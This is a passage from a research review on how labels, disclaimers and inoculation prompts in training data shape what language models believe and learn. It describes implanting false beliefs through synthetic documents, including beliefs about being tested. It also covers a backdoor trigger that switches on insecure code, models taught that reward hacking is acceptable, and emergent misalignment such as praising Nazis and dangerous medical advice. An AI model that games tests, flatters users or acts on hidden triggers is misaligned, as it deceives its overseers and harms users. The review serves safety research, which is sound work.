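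The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models, partly because the test requires knowledge that small models lack. A model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived can't be used to detect that a definition is wrong. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 and the larger GPT-Neo models. It appeared again in a second set of questions, about films, books and other creative works, but was smaller there on the ordinary questions.

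The results for T5, a model with a different design, are mixed, though Krasheninnikov and colleagues count them as a replication. When they trained T5 in two stages, the second-stage effect was clear on the questions about people but apparently absent on the questions about creative works.

The effect weakened as the researchers increased the batch size. It effectively disappeared with a batch of about 16,000, but the model also lost much of its general accuracy, so it isn't clear that batch size affects trust in particular. StepFun's batches of up to 16,384 sequences are about as large, but the comparison probably means little because 16,000 documents are nearly the whole training set in the experiment and only a tiny fraction of the text in pretraining.

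Two simpler experiments tested whether the effect occurs only in models with broad knowledge of the world. In the first, a very small language model was trained from scratch on aliases for the numbers 0 to 99. A definition might link the alias xyz to 42, and the model was asked whether an alias's number appeared in a list of eight. The effect was weak but statistically clear over 50 runs.

When the model trained on more than the usual 12 questions about each alias, it could easily reach 99% accuracy, but the definitions no longer made a difference in either stage because the questions alone had taught it what it needed. If real training works the same way, a model should learn little about a source from statements that repeat what plenty of other text already makes clear.

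The second experiment used an image classifier. The aliases were grids of handwritten digits, the definitions assigned a letter to each digit in the grid, and a pattern of black and white squares along the top of the image served as the tag. The classifier also used definitions more when they had the reliable pattern, provided the training set contained at least about 50 alias-definition pairs.

As a last check, the researchers put each definition directly before its question in the same document. The model learned to use definitions with the reliable tag and ignore those with the unreliable tag, and it did the same with new aliases. This is only an effect on how the model reads its prompt, since the prompt contains the definition and its tag at test time. The result shows that a model can learn to trust a label in its prompt without any change in what it learns from later training.

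All of these experiments used small artificial datasets, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave real training data to later work. Real documents rarely carry a tag that predicts their accuracy so reliably. Natural signs of credibility may also be weaker cues. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of how deeply models believe false facts learned from generated documents, found no strong effect from changing how credible the people and institutions in the documents seemed.

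### When two sources contradict each other

In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' second stage, each alias has only one definition. Berglund and colleagues instead trained models on two sources that contradict each other. They invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, and wrote descriptions in which the sources disagreed about each chatbot's task. For 40 of the chatbots, the training set also included descriptions with no source label, which agreed with one of the two sources. The researchers varied how often that source was TechNews.

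They then asked the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, what the other 20 chatbots do. The model had seen only the two conflicting reports about these chatbots. It gave TechNews's answer for 98% of them when the unlabelled descriptions had always agreed with TechNews, 100% when they had agreed 90% of the time, and 92% when they had agreed 75% of the time. The baseline, with the two sources equally reliable, was 60%. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

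In the third case, a model that only copied the sources' track records would have agreed with TechNews about 75% of the time. GPT-3 agreed with it well over 75% of the time, and mostly followed the more accurate source.

The formula for the Norwegian geese left open which source's habits a model follows when a prompt has no label. This result partly answers that question, because the model followed the source that other unlabelled text had agreed with. But the model may not have learned more from TechNews. It could have stored both reports equally well and learned that unlabelled text about chatbots usually repeats what TechNews reported. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' second stage is better evidence that a label changes how much a model can use from a new statement, because no other statement competes with it.

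Berglund and colleagues' test was also easy, since the model only had to recall a description. When they instead required the model to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable source described, the early results were inconclusive.

### Training a model to trust a tag in the prompt

Those two studies tested models without the labels. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes training a model to trust a label that stays in the prompt. The work started from *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on many generated documents written as if a chosen claim were true. Safety researchers use this method to give a model false beliefs, for example about whether it is being tested, but every new set of claims needs a new training run. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would believe any fact they put inside a particular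 tag.

They used AI models to generate about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas, and to write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat those facts as true. In training, each document follows a masked tag that contains its fact. For example, one tag contains the claim that the Juno mission found that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had disappeared, and its document is a farewell to the storm.

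They trained their main model, based on Qwen3-8B, on nearly 500,000 documents about roughly 1,000 facts. Some of the documents were about true facts, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They also mixed in ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, together with the original model's answers. Without these, the training affected the model's answers even when the prompt had no tag.

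Each test conversation starts with a new false fact in the tag, followed by questions that depend on it. One false fact is that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and one question is how high Canada's capital sits above sea level. An answer counts as belief only if it fits the false fact and neither the answer nor the model's written reasoning cites the tag or the prompt as the source, so an answer that begins "the provided facts state" fails.

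On simple questions about facts that were not in its training, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after training on 10,000, a gain of about 10 points for each tenfold increase in the number of facts. Adding more documents about the same facts helped much less, and there was little gain beyond 100 documents per fact. The model seems to have learned a general rule about the tag, which required training on a variety of facts.

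The new facts in that test came from the same generator as the training facts, which may have made them easier to accept, so Sutradhar and Roger also tried 50 false claims from two public datasets, such as "Kuching is a province of Taiwan". The rate was lower but rose in the same way, from about 16% with 100 training facts to about 60% with 4,000.

This kind of trust differs from implicit meta-learning. The model never trained on the facts in the test, so its weights can't contain them, and it treats them as true only because the tag is in the prompt. Training changed how the model responds to the tag, much as in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' check with definitions in the prompt.

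The method may even keep facts out of the weights. Each tag reveals the central fact of the document after it, so the model has less to learn from the document, as in the contextual shadowing that Park and colleagues found. All three *learning rates* tested, which set the size of each update, made the model believe false facts in the tag. At the lowest rate, which Sutradhar and Roger chose, belief without the tag stayed at the original model's level, while the two higher rates raised it.

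Putting a tag before the false facts also did less damage to the model's general ability to tell real things from invented ones. When asked whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional, the original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%, and the model trained with the tag gave it 11.6%. Models that had each trained on a single false fact in the usual way, without a tag, gave it 34.3%.

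The beliefs were weaker under challenge. In one test, a user asked the model whether it was sure, then told it that authoritative sources contradicted it. The model with the tag still asserted the false fact after both objections in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained on a single fact in the usual way did so more often than the model with the tag, and they also did better on questions that assumed the true fact.

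Behaviour alone can't show whether a model believes a fact or is only going along with the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger therefore used a *Jacobian lens*, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and counted how many of the top ten words were ones such as "false" and "mistaken". At the end of a tag containing a false fact, the original model averaged 0.53 such words, compared with 0.01 for a true fact. The trained model averaged 0.01 for both.

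They also placed false statements at the start of the conversation, with and without the tag. The trained models averaged a little over 0.3 such words without the tag, well below the original model's 1.74, and almost none with it. Training had made the models less sceptical of the prompt in general, and the tag removed nearly all the remaining scepticism.

Sutradhar and Roger found similar trends in two other models of about the same size, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, but not in the larger Qwen3.6-27B, which mostly learned to follow the tag as an instruction. After training on 1,000 or more facts, Qwen acted on the false fact about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt.

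## The view that models absorb a passage whatever the label says

The tags in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments were random strings, so the model had to learn from training which ones marked reliable text. A large model can already interpret a disclaimer in plain English. In *Believe It or Not*, Stewart Slocum and colleagues opened documents with a warning that their contents were untrue, but for most claims the warning made almost no difference to what the model learned.

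### How synthetic documents implant a claim

Slocum and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether synthetic document fine-tuning, the method that Sutradhar and Roger later built on, makes a model believe a false claim or only repeat it. The method starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. It covers background and consequences so that the documents written from it agree with one another. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, someone has to decide whether a year on Earth would still last as long. A language model then lists types of document, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks, thinks of ideas for each, writes the documents and revises them.

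The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open assistant model from Meta, for each of 24 false claims. Each training set combined 40,000 documents about the claim, averaging about 500 tokens each (about 20 million tokens altogether), with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The researchers sorted the claims into classes by how plausible a model would find them. Two of the classes depend on the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date at which its original training text ends.

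| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The United States dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

Slocum and colleagues measured belief in three ways. The first, *generality*, is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. One of the egregious claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model trained on this claim to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged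 whether each answer matched the false claim or the truth.

*Robustness* is whether the belief survives a challenge. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim in a four-turn debate.

To measure *internal representation*, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, on 200 everyday statements to separate true from false ones using the model's internal activity. They then applied the probe to the implanted claims.

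Models trained on the documents used most claims outside the egregious class in unrelated tasks and defended them in debate, and the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. A model that only had the claim in a persuasive prompt also used it in tasks, but often abandoned it when challenged.

Belief in the egregious claims was more brittle. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. The results for events after the cutoff also need some caution, because the real events were surprising and so the model often favoured the false version before it was trained on it.

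A stricter probe also distinguished most implanted claims from real knowledge. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and trained the probe on those claims, each time testing it on one left out of its training. The probe detected most of the false claims but missed all five false events dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it, so only the most plausible falsehoods were indistinguishable from knowledge by this test.

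### Warnings at the top of the documents

After showing that the documents implant beliefs, Slocum and colleagues added warnings to them. The shortest warning described the text as a synthetic document inserted into training data to make models believe something false. A longer one also summarized the false account and pointed out which parts were untrue. A third, meant to be hard to miss, introduced the text as "a fake document from Makebelievistan".

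All three weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones, and making the warning longer or more emphatic didn't help.

The models understood the warnings. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models detected the disclaimer and identified the documents as false. Slocum and colleagues suggest that models either don't use this ability during training, or recognise the documents as false and absorb their contents anyway.

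Even without a warning, the original Llama model rated synthetic documents on most topics as highly artificial, often nearly as much so as documents with a warning. Training on them still led it to treat their claims as true. After training, each model rated the documents about the claim it was trained on as more realistic than the original model had. For some of the more plausible claims, the trained models rated the documents as more realistic than genuine web pages. A developer who asks a trained model whether its training documents looked suspicious may therefore get a reassuring answer because the training worked.

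Knowing about synthetic document fine-tuning in general did not protect the models either. The researchers first trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the method, then on the false documents, and it believed the claims as much as before. Adding the blog post to the prompt after a model had learned a claim also made no difference.

Models might read more critically in a conversation than in a long document, so Slocum and colleagues repeated the test with invented chats in which an assistant asserts the claim. Without a warning, the chats implanted claims about as well as documents did, as long as the loss covered both the user's and the assistant's messages. They then added a warning at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply. Both placements weakened belief in egregious claims, with a slightly larger effect when the warning was in the user's message,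 but neither affected belief in plausible claims.

These results may understate how much the warnings reduced learning, because the experiments used so many documents. In a separate experiment without warnings, belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By 10,000, the models gave mostly false answers to direct questions about subtle claims and events before the cutoff. If a warning made each document half as effective, 40,000 documents would have the effect of 20,000, which is still more than enough, so belief in a plausible claim would look unchanged. Egregious claims need more documents, so the same loss would be visible with those. Testing the warnings on 2,000 documents would show whether this happened.

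The number of documents may also help explain why Sutradhar and Roger's model didn't believe the facts once the tag was gone. They used a low learning rate and about 500 documents per fact, compared with about 40,000 for Slocum and colleagues.

The wording of a warning may matter more than its length. In an informal fine-tuning experiment, LessWrong forum user gabeorosan found that models mostly ignored a flat statement that the document below was false. Attributing the document to a known fiction writer, or quoting a credible expert who called it false, significantly lowered the models' belief in it, even though the framings were about the same length. The suggested reason is that models have seen stories with authors and experts who dispute claims, but have rarely seen a document preceded by a bare denial. This evidence is weak, but it fits one result from *Believe It or Not*, in which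 a change of wording had a much larger effect than any of the disclaimers.

### Telling the model to pretend

In this version, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats that each began with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. The prompt gave the full false account, stated that it was false, and told the assistant to pretend it was true while talking to the user. The researchers then removed the prompt and asked their usual questions. In its answers, the model did not treat even the plausible claims as true.

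The same instruction was less effective in documents. The researchers put a summary of the false account at the top of each document, followed by an instruction to pretend it was true. This completely prevented belief in the egregious claims. It also substantially lowered belief when a model read the true and false accounts side by side and chose the more likely one. But unlike the chat version, it did not prevent belief in every class of claim.

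Slocum and colleagues think that pretending lets the model associate the false answers with a role, leaving its ordinary truthful behaviour unchanged. However, the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the instruction to pretend, because the system prompt also contained the whole false account. Contextual shadowing may therefore have weakened what the model learned from the replies. Shadowing can't be the whole explanation, because the longer disclaimer on the documents also summarised the account and had little effect. Training on chats with the full account and a plain warning, but no instruction to pretend, would show how much the instruction contributed.

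All of these methods train the model to produce the false statement, whatever comes before it, but a developer can instead train it to produce the correction. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, paired 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science with corrections from fact-checkers, and marked each claim as false. They mixed these pairs with about 30,600 ordinary questions and answers and fine-tuned four small models on the mixture.

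On average, the models rejected 76.0% of new false claims, up from 45.8%, and their accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84% of new false claims about health, 69% of those about science and 62% of those about politics, so some of the skill carried over to other subjects.

The rejection test contained only false claims, so a model that had learned to reject every claim would also have done well on it. Every false claim also came with both a label and a correction, so the results can't separate the label's effect from the correction's. But in Raza and colleagues' training, a model lowers its loss by rejecting the false claim, whereas a model trained on a disclaimer followed by a false document lowers its loss by predicting the falsehood.

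### Credentials, tags and plain negation

If models ignore explicit warnings, they may also ignore subtler signs of reliability. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to vary who appeared to be making the claim. One version cited well-known, credible people and institutions, another cited believable invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations and marks of authority. The three versions implanted the claims equally well.

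A fourth version replaced technical language with everyday words, and this did lower belief on some tests. The drop was largest when the model had to compare the true and false accounts. Those accounts are full of technical language, so the model may simply have had less practice with the terms. The rewriting also made the documents more generic. Slocum and colleagues conclude that credibility matters less than whether the documents agree with one another and state the claim directly. Making the documents look more realistic, for instance by removing placeholders such as "[Name Here]", also had much less effect than making them consistent and direct.

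This seems to contradict Krasheninnikov and colleagues, whose model learned more from statements under a tag that had marked reliable text. The two experiments differ in several ways, any of which could explain the disagreement:

| | Reliable and unreliable tags | Warnings and credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Text about each new claim | One short definition | 40,000 documents |
| What the model already knew | Nothing about the alias | Usually something that contradicts the claim |
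| Earlier evidence about the label in the experiment | The tag had predicted which definitions fit the answers | None |
| Effect on learning | Small but statistically clear | Little or none, except for warnings on egregious claims |

The number of documents matters because a small effect on each one can disappear after enough repetition. The model's prior knowledge also matters. Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the false answer in two-option questions. On most tests, this probability accounted for around 60% of the variation between claims in how firmly the model believed them after training. The model has no prior knowledge of an alias such as "xyz", so it can learn about it only from the tag and the definition.

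The difference in track record is probably the most important for anyone designing labels. In *Believe It or Not*, every document about a claim carried the same warning, and the training data included no questions and answers showing that the warning was right. The model could lower its loss by learning the claim, and nothing in the training penalised it for ignoring the warning. Invented and famous experts supported the same claim in separate training runs, so the model never had to choose between them. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) studies how models choose between conflicting sources in a prompt. It isolates the effect of the source by having sources disagree about equally plausible facts. A training experiment could test the effect of credentials in the same way.

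Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran a small test that falls between the two designs. They skipped the stage that shows the model which tags are reliable, and trained it only on definitions that used "is" and "is not" instead of random strings, so the labels' meaning came only from ordinary English. When asked directly which person an alias referred to, the model had learned more from the "is" definitions. But on questions about the person, such as which country they had lived in, it did no better with "is" than with "is not".

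Random tags that proved right in training had affected both kinds of question, so a label with that record may have more effect than one the model merely understands. The comparison is rough, though, because if "is not" came at the front of the definition, where the random tags usually went, the model would have read "is not xyz Curie", which is unnatural English.

### A prefix that changes when a fact comes up

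Slocum and colleagues' standard recipe already put the same label, a meaningless `<DOCTAG>` marker, at the start of every synthetic document and masked it. The label was not meant to affect belief.

The marker was meant to prevent a side effect of training on so much text about one topic. One false claim was that a committee advising the US drug regulator had unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. A model trained on this claim without the marker or the added web pages sometimes mentioned Relyvrio when asked in general terms how the regulator evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases. Some models could also name the topic of their recent training when asked to guess it.

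The marker "DOCTAG" appears above every synthetic document and no web page, so a model can learn to expect the topic only after the marker. Models trained with it mentioned the claim much less often in distantly related answers, and they almost entirely lost the ability to guess what they had been trained on. But when the researchers asked about the claim itself without the marker, the models' belief in it was largely unchanged.

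When the researchers trained the model to predict the marker instead of masking it, belief fell, especially on questions about the claim's consequences and on the comparison of true and false accounts. They don't explain why. The web pages also helped, since models trained without them mentioned the claim more often.

For some purposes, the marker can limit an implanted fact's influence too much. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) describe using the method at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Their models often recalled an implanted fact when asked about it but did not use it in the tasks where it was supposed to matter. To make the models recall the fact more readily, they dropped the marker and, in some experiments, the web pages too.

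Putting the prompt from the later test above each training document helped most, so that the model learned the fact in the presence of the text that would later need to trigger it. This worked well with some models, but others began to write like web pages and became much worse assistants, so Højmark and Scheurer largely stopped using it. Their post offers practical advice, and they didn't run a controlled comparison of each change, but it shows that Slocum and colleagues' success with practical tasks doesn't automatically carry over to other models and tasks.

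### When an absorbed claim fails to guide later training

A belief can pass the tests in *Believe It or Not* without having the effect a developer wants. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used the same recipe, including the masked marker, to teach Llama 3.3 70B that *reward hacking* is acceptable. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test, for example by ending a program before the checks on it can run. The roughly 56,000 documents presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix such flaws.

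The documents seemed to work. The model spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended this opinion in debate, and approved of its own examples of it. Jose and Stastny then trained the model on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. Earlier research had found that models that learn to cheat this way often start to misbehave in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny hoped that a model that saw cheating as harmless would not.

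The model misbehaved more when its training included the documents. The four training runs with them scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misaligned behaviour, while five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The documents had already raised the score on one of the tests before the model learned to cheat, but the difference remained with that test excluded.

In another experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions, and the models did adopt those opinions after learning to cheat. They conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association but struggle to override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and other bad behaviour. In both experiments, the models' answers had suggested that they believed the documents. A model's answers about a belief are therefore a poor guide to how that belief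 will affect what it learns next.

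## The view that an instruction placed first can keep a behaviour from spreading

Language models learn behaviour as well as facts from training text, so a model trained on text that contains insults will sometimes write insults. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried to let models learn from such text without imitating it. A program scored every sentence for toxic language, and the researchers put one of two special tokens before it to mark it as good or bad. After training, they put the good token at the start of each text they asked the model to write.

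Their models had only 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens, but the labels had a large effect. The average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 with the labels. The labels also reduced leaks of personal information and violations of the Python style guide. Discarding the bad text gave a better score than labelling it only on code style. Using labels throughout pretraining reduced toxicity much more than introducing them during fine-tuning.

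The good token, which served as the frame, was always present during testing, so the test can't show how the bad text would affect a model given no label. Later researchers removed the frame before testing and also tried frames that request the bad behaviour.

### The same insecure code, requested for teaching

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code without mentioning that it has a security flaw. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, in ways such as praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example.

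As a control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a computer security class. The wording and the reason varied between conversations. Models trained on these conversations did not become broadly misaligned. The assistant's responses were the same in both datasets, so the difference in the models' behaviour must come from the requests. Betley and colleagues suggested that a teaching request explains the insecure code, so there is no need to assume that the assistant is malicious.

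In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the control with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They sampled 100 answers to each of eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Across seven training runs, the models trained on teaching requests almost never gave misaligned answers, and neither did models trained on secure code. But the misalignment could return when a prompt resembled the training requests.

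The teaching request affected how far the behaviour spread, but the models still learned to write insecure code. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) that models trained with the request wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original conversations, even when nobody asked for it.

### One example from training to testing

Tan and colleagues see the teaching request as one case of a more general method. The method uses an *inoculation prompt*, an instruction that asks for an unwanted behaviour. Developers add it to training examples that show the behaviour, then remove it before anyone uses the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently and published it in the same month, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*.

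In the simplest example, Tan and colleagues took school mathematics questions and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. One question is how many clips Natalia sold if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May, and its rewritten answer ends "72 CLIPS EN TOTAL EN ABRIL Y MAYO". Suppose a developer wants a model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish. Ordinary fine-tuning on these examples teaches both, and the model then answers unrelated questions in capitalised Spanish too.

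Every answer in the training examples was both in Spanish and in capitals. The researchers left the questions and answers unchanged and put "You always speak in Spanish" above every example as a system prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these examples, removed the prompt and asked 100 general questions. The model almost never answered in Spanish, but it still often used capitals. When they trained with a prompt about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never in capitals.

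They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, and reported exact rates under two system prompts that differed from the inoculation prompts:

| Prompt in training | English in capitals, "helpful assistant" prompt | Spanish without capitals, same prompt | English in capitals, with "Be concise" added | Spanish without capitals, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
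| Requests Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| Requests capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

The prompt about capitals separated the traits almost perfectly, but the prompt about Spanish was less reliable, and its success depended on which system prompt the researchers used in the test.

An inoculation prompt can also target part of a dataset. When half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, a model with ordinary fine-tuning answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. Adding the Spanish prompt to only the Spanish half made the model reliably answer in French.

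### Preventing emergent misalignment

Tan and colleagues then used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: Betley and colleagues' insecure code, examples of reward hacking, and unusual but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. On all three, the prompt greatly reduced misaligned answers in GPT-4.1, though a few remained. It also worked in GPT-4.1 mini and in an open model with 32 billion parameters.

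As with the teaching request, the models kept the narrow behaviour. Without the prompt, they still wrote insecure code, exploited flawed tests in tasks like those in training, and expressed unusual tastes. On two tests of general knowledge and reasoning, models trained on insecure code did about the same whether or not their training included the prompt.

An instruction's content and exact wording both affect how well it keeps a behaviour from spreading. Tan and colleagues tested this on the insecure code, because any unfamiliar text above the training examples might have had the same effect by making the training conditions differ from those in which the model was later used. A prompt stating that the model's code often contained a subtle error prevented most of the misalignment. A meaningless string did not, and neither did a closely matched prompt stating only that the model wrote code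 and that users often asked for code. Changing a single word also mattered. "You are malicious" reduced misaligned answers to nearly zero, while "You are evil" had much less effect.

A prompt can weaken a behaviour even when the developer can't locate it in the data. The researchers built a dataset with a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. It contained 6,000 requests with a special string, all answered with insecure code, and 6,000 without it, all answered with secure code. A model trained on this dataset gave misaligned answers when the string appeared. The researchers also tried adding a prompt to every training example. A prompt that described the assistant as evil only when "an unusual token" appeared largely disabled the trigger, although it didn't name the string. A prompt that simply described the assistant as evil was much less effective.

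In one experiment by Tan and colleagues, a prompt could prevent an unwanted trait without requesting it. The researchers instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 to love owls, had it write lists of random numbers, and fine-tuned another copy on about 30,000 of these lists. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. Using prompts about loving owls during fine-tuning prevented the increase, and so did a prompt about hating them, but one about loving birds did not. The researchers suspect that the lists had made the word "owl" more prominent to the model, and that any mention of owls in training accounted for this prominence.

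### Learning a skill from flawed examples

Wichers and colleagues asked whether a model could learn a useful skill from data that also taught a bad habit. They used four tasks:

| Task and model | Wanted skill | Bad habit in the data | Inoculation prompt | Irrelevant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems, Qwen 2 7B | Writing correct code | Returning only the answer that the visible test expects | "Your code should only work on the provided test case" | "Do not write any code in C#" |
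| Restaurant reviews, Llama 3 8B | Predicting the rating | Giving high ratings whenever a review mentions ambiance | "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews" | The same sentence about shoe size |
| Greatest common divisors, Gemma 2B | Solving the problem | Agreeing with the user, who is always right in training | "Behave as if the above solution is correct" | "Answer in English" |
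| Replies in a Reddit debate forum, Qwen 2 7B | Persuading people | Insulting them | "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" | A request for a reply in English |

The irrelevant prompts did much worse than the good inoculation prompts on all four tasks. Most inoculation prompts also did better than an earlier method, which trains on the original data and adds a safety instruction only when the model is in use.

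The most surprising result is in coding. The model was trained only on cheating solutions, yet with two of the four inoculation prompts it solved more problems correctly than before training. Wichers and colleagues think it still learned from these solutions how to follow instructions and write valid Python. When half the solutions were correct, the trained model was better than the original with every inoculation prompt.

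For the restaurant reviews, the researchers tested the models on data where reviews mentioning ambiance had low ratings. The best prompt restored most of the accuracy that a model lost by learning the false pattern. For the Reddit replies, four of the five prompts reduced insults.

The mathematics task shows how narrow the effect can be. In testing, the user sometimes proposed a wrong answer, and the researchers counted how often the model agreed. It agreed less often after training with most of the prompts that described the user as correct. But changing the first word of "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond" removed most of the benefit. Training with prompts that asked for praise made the model praise users less, but it still agreed with their mistakes.

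### Choosing the prompt

Because such small changes in wording matter, developers need a way to choose a prompt without a training run for each candidate. Wichers and colleagues propose testing the candidates on the model before training. The prompt that draws out the most unwanted behaviour then should suppress it best after training.

Their reasoning fits in one equation. For a trait scored from 0 to 100, with all scores on the left taken without the inoculation prompt,

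change in the trait = k × (level in the training data − level the prompt already draws out)

Here k is the share of the learning under the prompt that carries over to ordinary use. Suppose the training answers score 90 for rudeness, the untrained model scores 10, and k is 1. Without an inoculation prompt, training raises the model's score by 80 points. If a prompt makes the untrained model score 85, training adds only 5 points, and the model scores 15 once the prompt is removed. If a weaker prompt makes the untrained model score only 30, the trained model scores 70 without it. In a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, the researchers measured k for several traits and found it was usually close to 1.

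To test the rule, they compared how strongly each prompt drew out the bad habit with how well it worked in training. The correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship, was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews and 0.69 for the Reddit replies. It was 0.57 both for agreeing with users and for cheating by Mixtral, a second model they tested on the coding task.

The rule has exceptions. Three prompts that strongly drew out agreement with users worked poorly in training. Showing Mixtral an example of a cheating solution did not make it cheat, but worked well as an inoculation prompt. None of the prompts made the untrained Qwen 2 cheat either, although several worked very well. The rule is therefore useful for deciding which prompts to try first, but a developer who discarded every prompt that failed the test would sometimes discard a good one.

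Tan and colleagues have better evidence that drawing out a trait matters, because they varied whether the same prompt drew it out. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". Then they trained it further on German answers. When this second round used an ordinary prompt, the model afterwards answered in German even as Bob. When the second round used "You are Alice", the model still answered in Spanish as Bob. The Alice prompt gave no such protection if the researchers skipped the first round, so the name had no connection with German. The protection was weaker in a similar experiment where Alice spoke in capitals.

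### Traits that a prompt cannot draw out

Some behaviours are hard to elicit with a prompt because the model may refuse, not know how to do what the prompt asks, or not follow instructions reliably. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested one case of each in *Inoculation Adapters*.

The test of an unfamiliar skill used a 70-billion-parameter model, trained on 50,000 French answers written in a cipher. The first letter of each word moves seven places along the alphabet, the second eight, the third nine, and so on, which turns "oui" into "vcr". The aim was for the model to learn to speak French but not to use the cipher. The inoculation prompt explained the cipher in full, but the model couldn't write in it before this training, and the prompt failed to keep the model from learning it.

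In the second case, the training answers combined hate speech with capital letters, which were the wanted trait. The model refused the inoculation prompt's instruction to produce hate speech, and the prompt didn't suppress hate speech after training. The third case was excessive agreement with users in a *base model*, which has been through pretraining but not the later training that makes an assistant. Base models follow system prompts unreliably, and the inoculation prompt failed here too.

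This last result conflicts with Wichers and colleagues' coding experiment, in which prompts worked on a base model without first getting it to cheat. The two experiments used different models and behaviours, so it isn't clear why their results differ.

Riché and colleagues instead replace the prompt with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that attaches to a model. They train one adapter to produce the unwanted trait, then attach and freeze it. A second adapter then learns from the mixed data, and the developers discard the first before using the model. Because the frozen adapter already produces the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. The model learned French without reliably learning the cipher, although the training data contained no ordinary French words. Adapters also suppressed the hate speech and partly suppressed the excessive agreement.

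An adapter with random weights had almost no effect, and one trained on an unrelated trait had much less effect than one trained on the relevant trait. Like the controls for prompts, these show that the model has to be producing the relevant trait during training. But the method takes more work than writing a sentence, because the developer needs examples that show the unwanted trait separately.

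### Whether wanted traits survive

One objection is that an inoculation prompt might also suppress the wanted trait. Wichers and colleagues' equation applies to any trait, so it predicts that this should happen when the prompt also draws out the wanted trait, because training then has little of it left to add.

They tested the prediction with GPT-4.1 mini. In one experiment, the training answers were both playful and brief, and the inoculation prompt was an instruction to answer briefly. The trained model was almost as playful as one trained without the prompt, but it learned almost none of the brevity. In another, the answers were both empathetic and playful, and the prompt was an instruction to be playful. The model learned neither trait, because playful answers tend to sound empathetic too and the prompt had elicited both. A developer can check for this problem before training by giving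 the model the prompt and measuring how much of the wanted trait its answers show.

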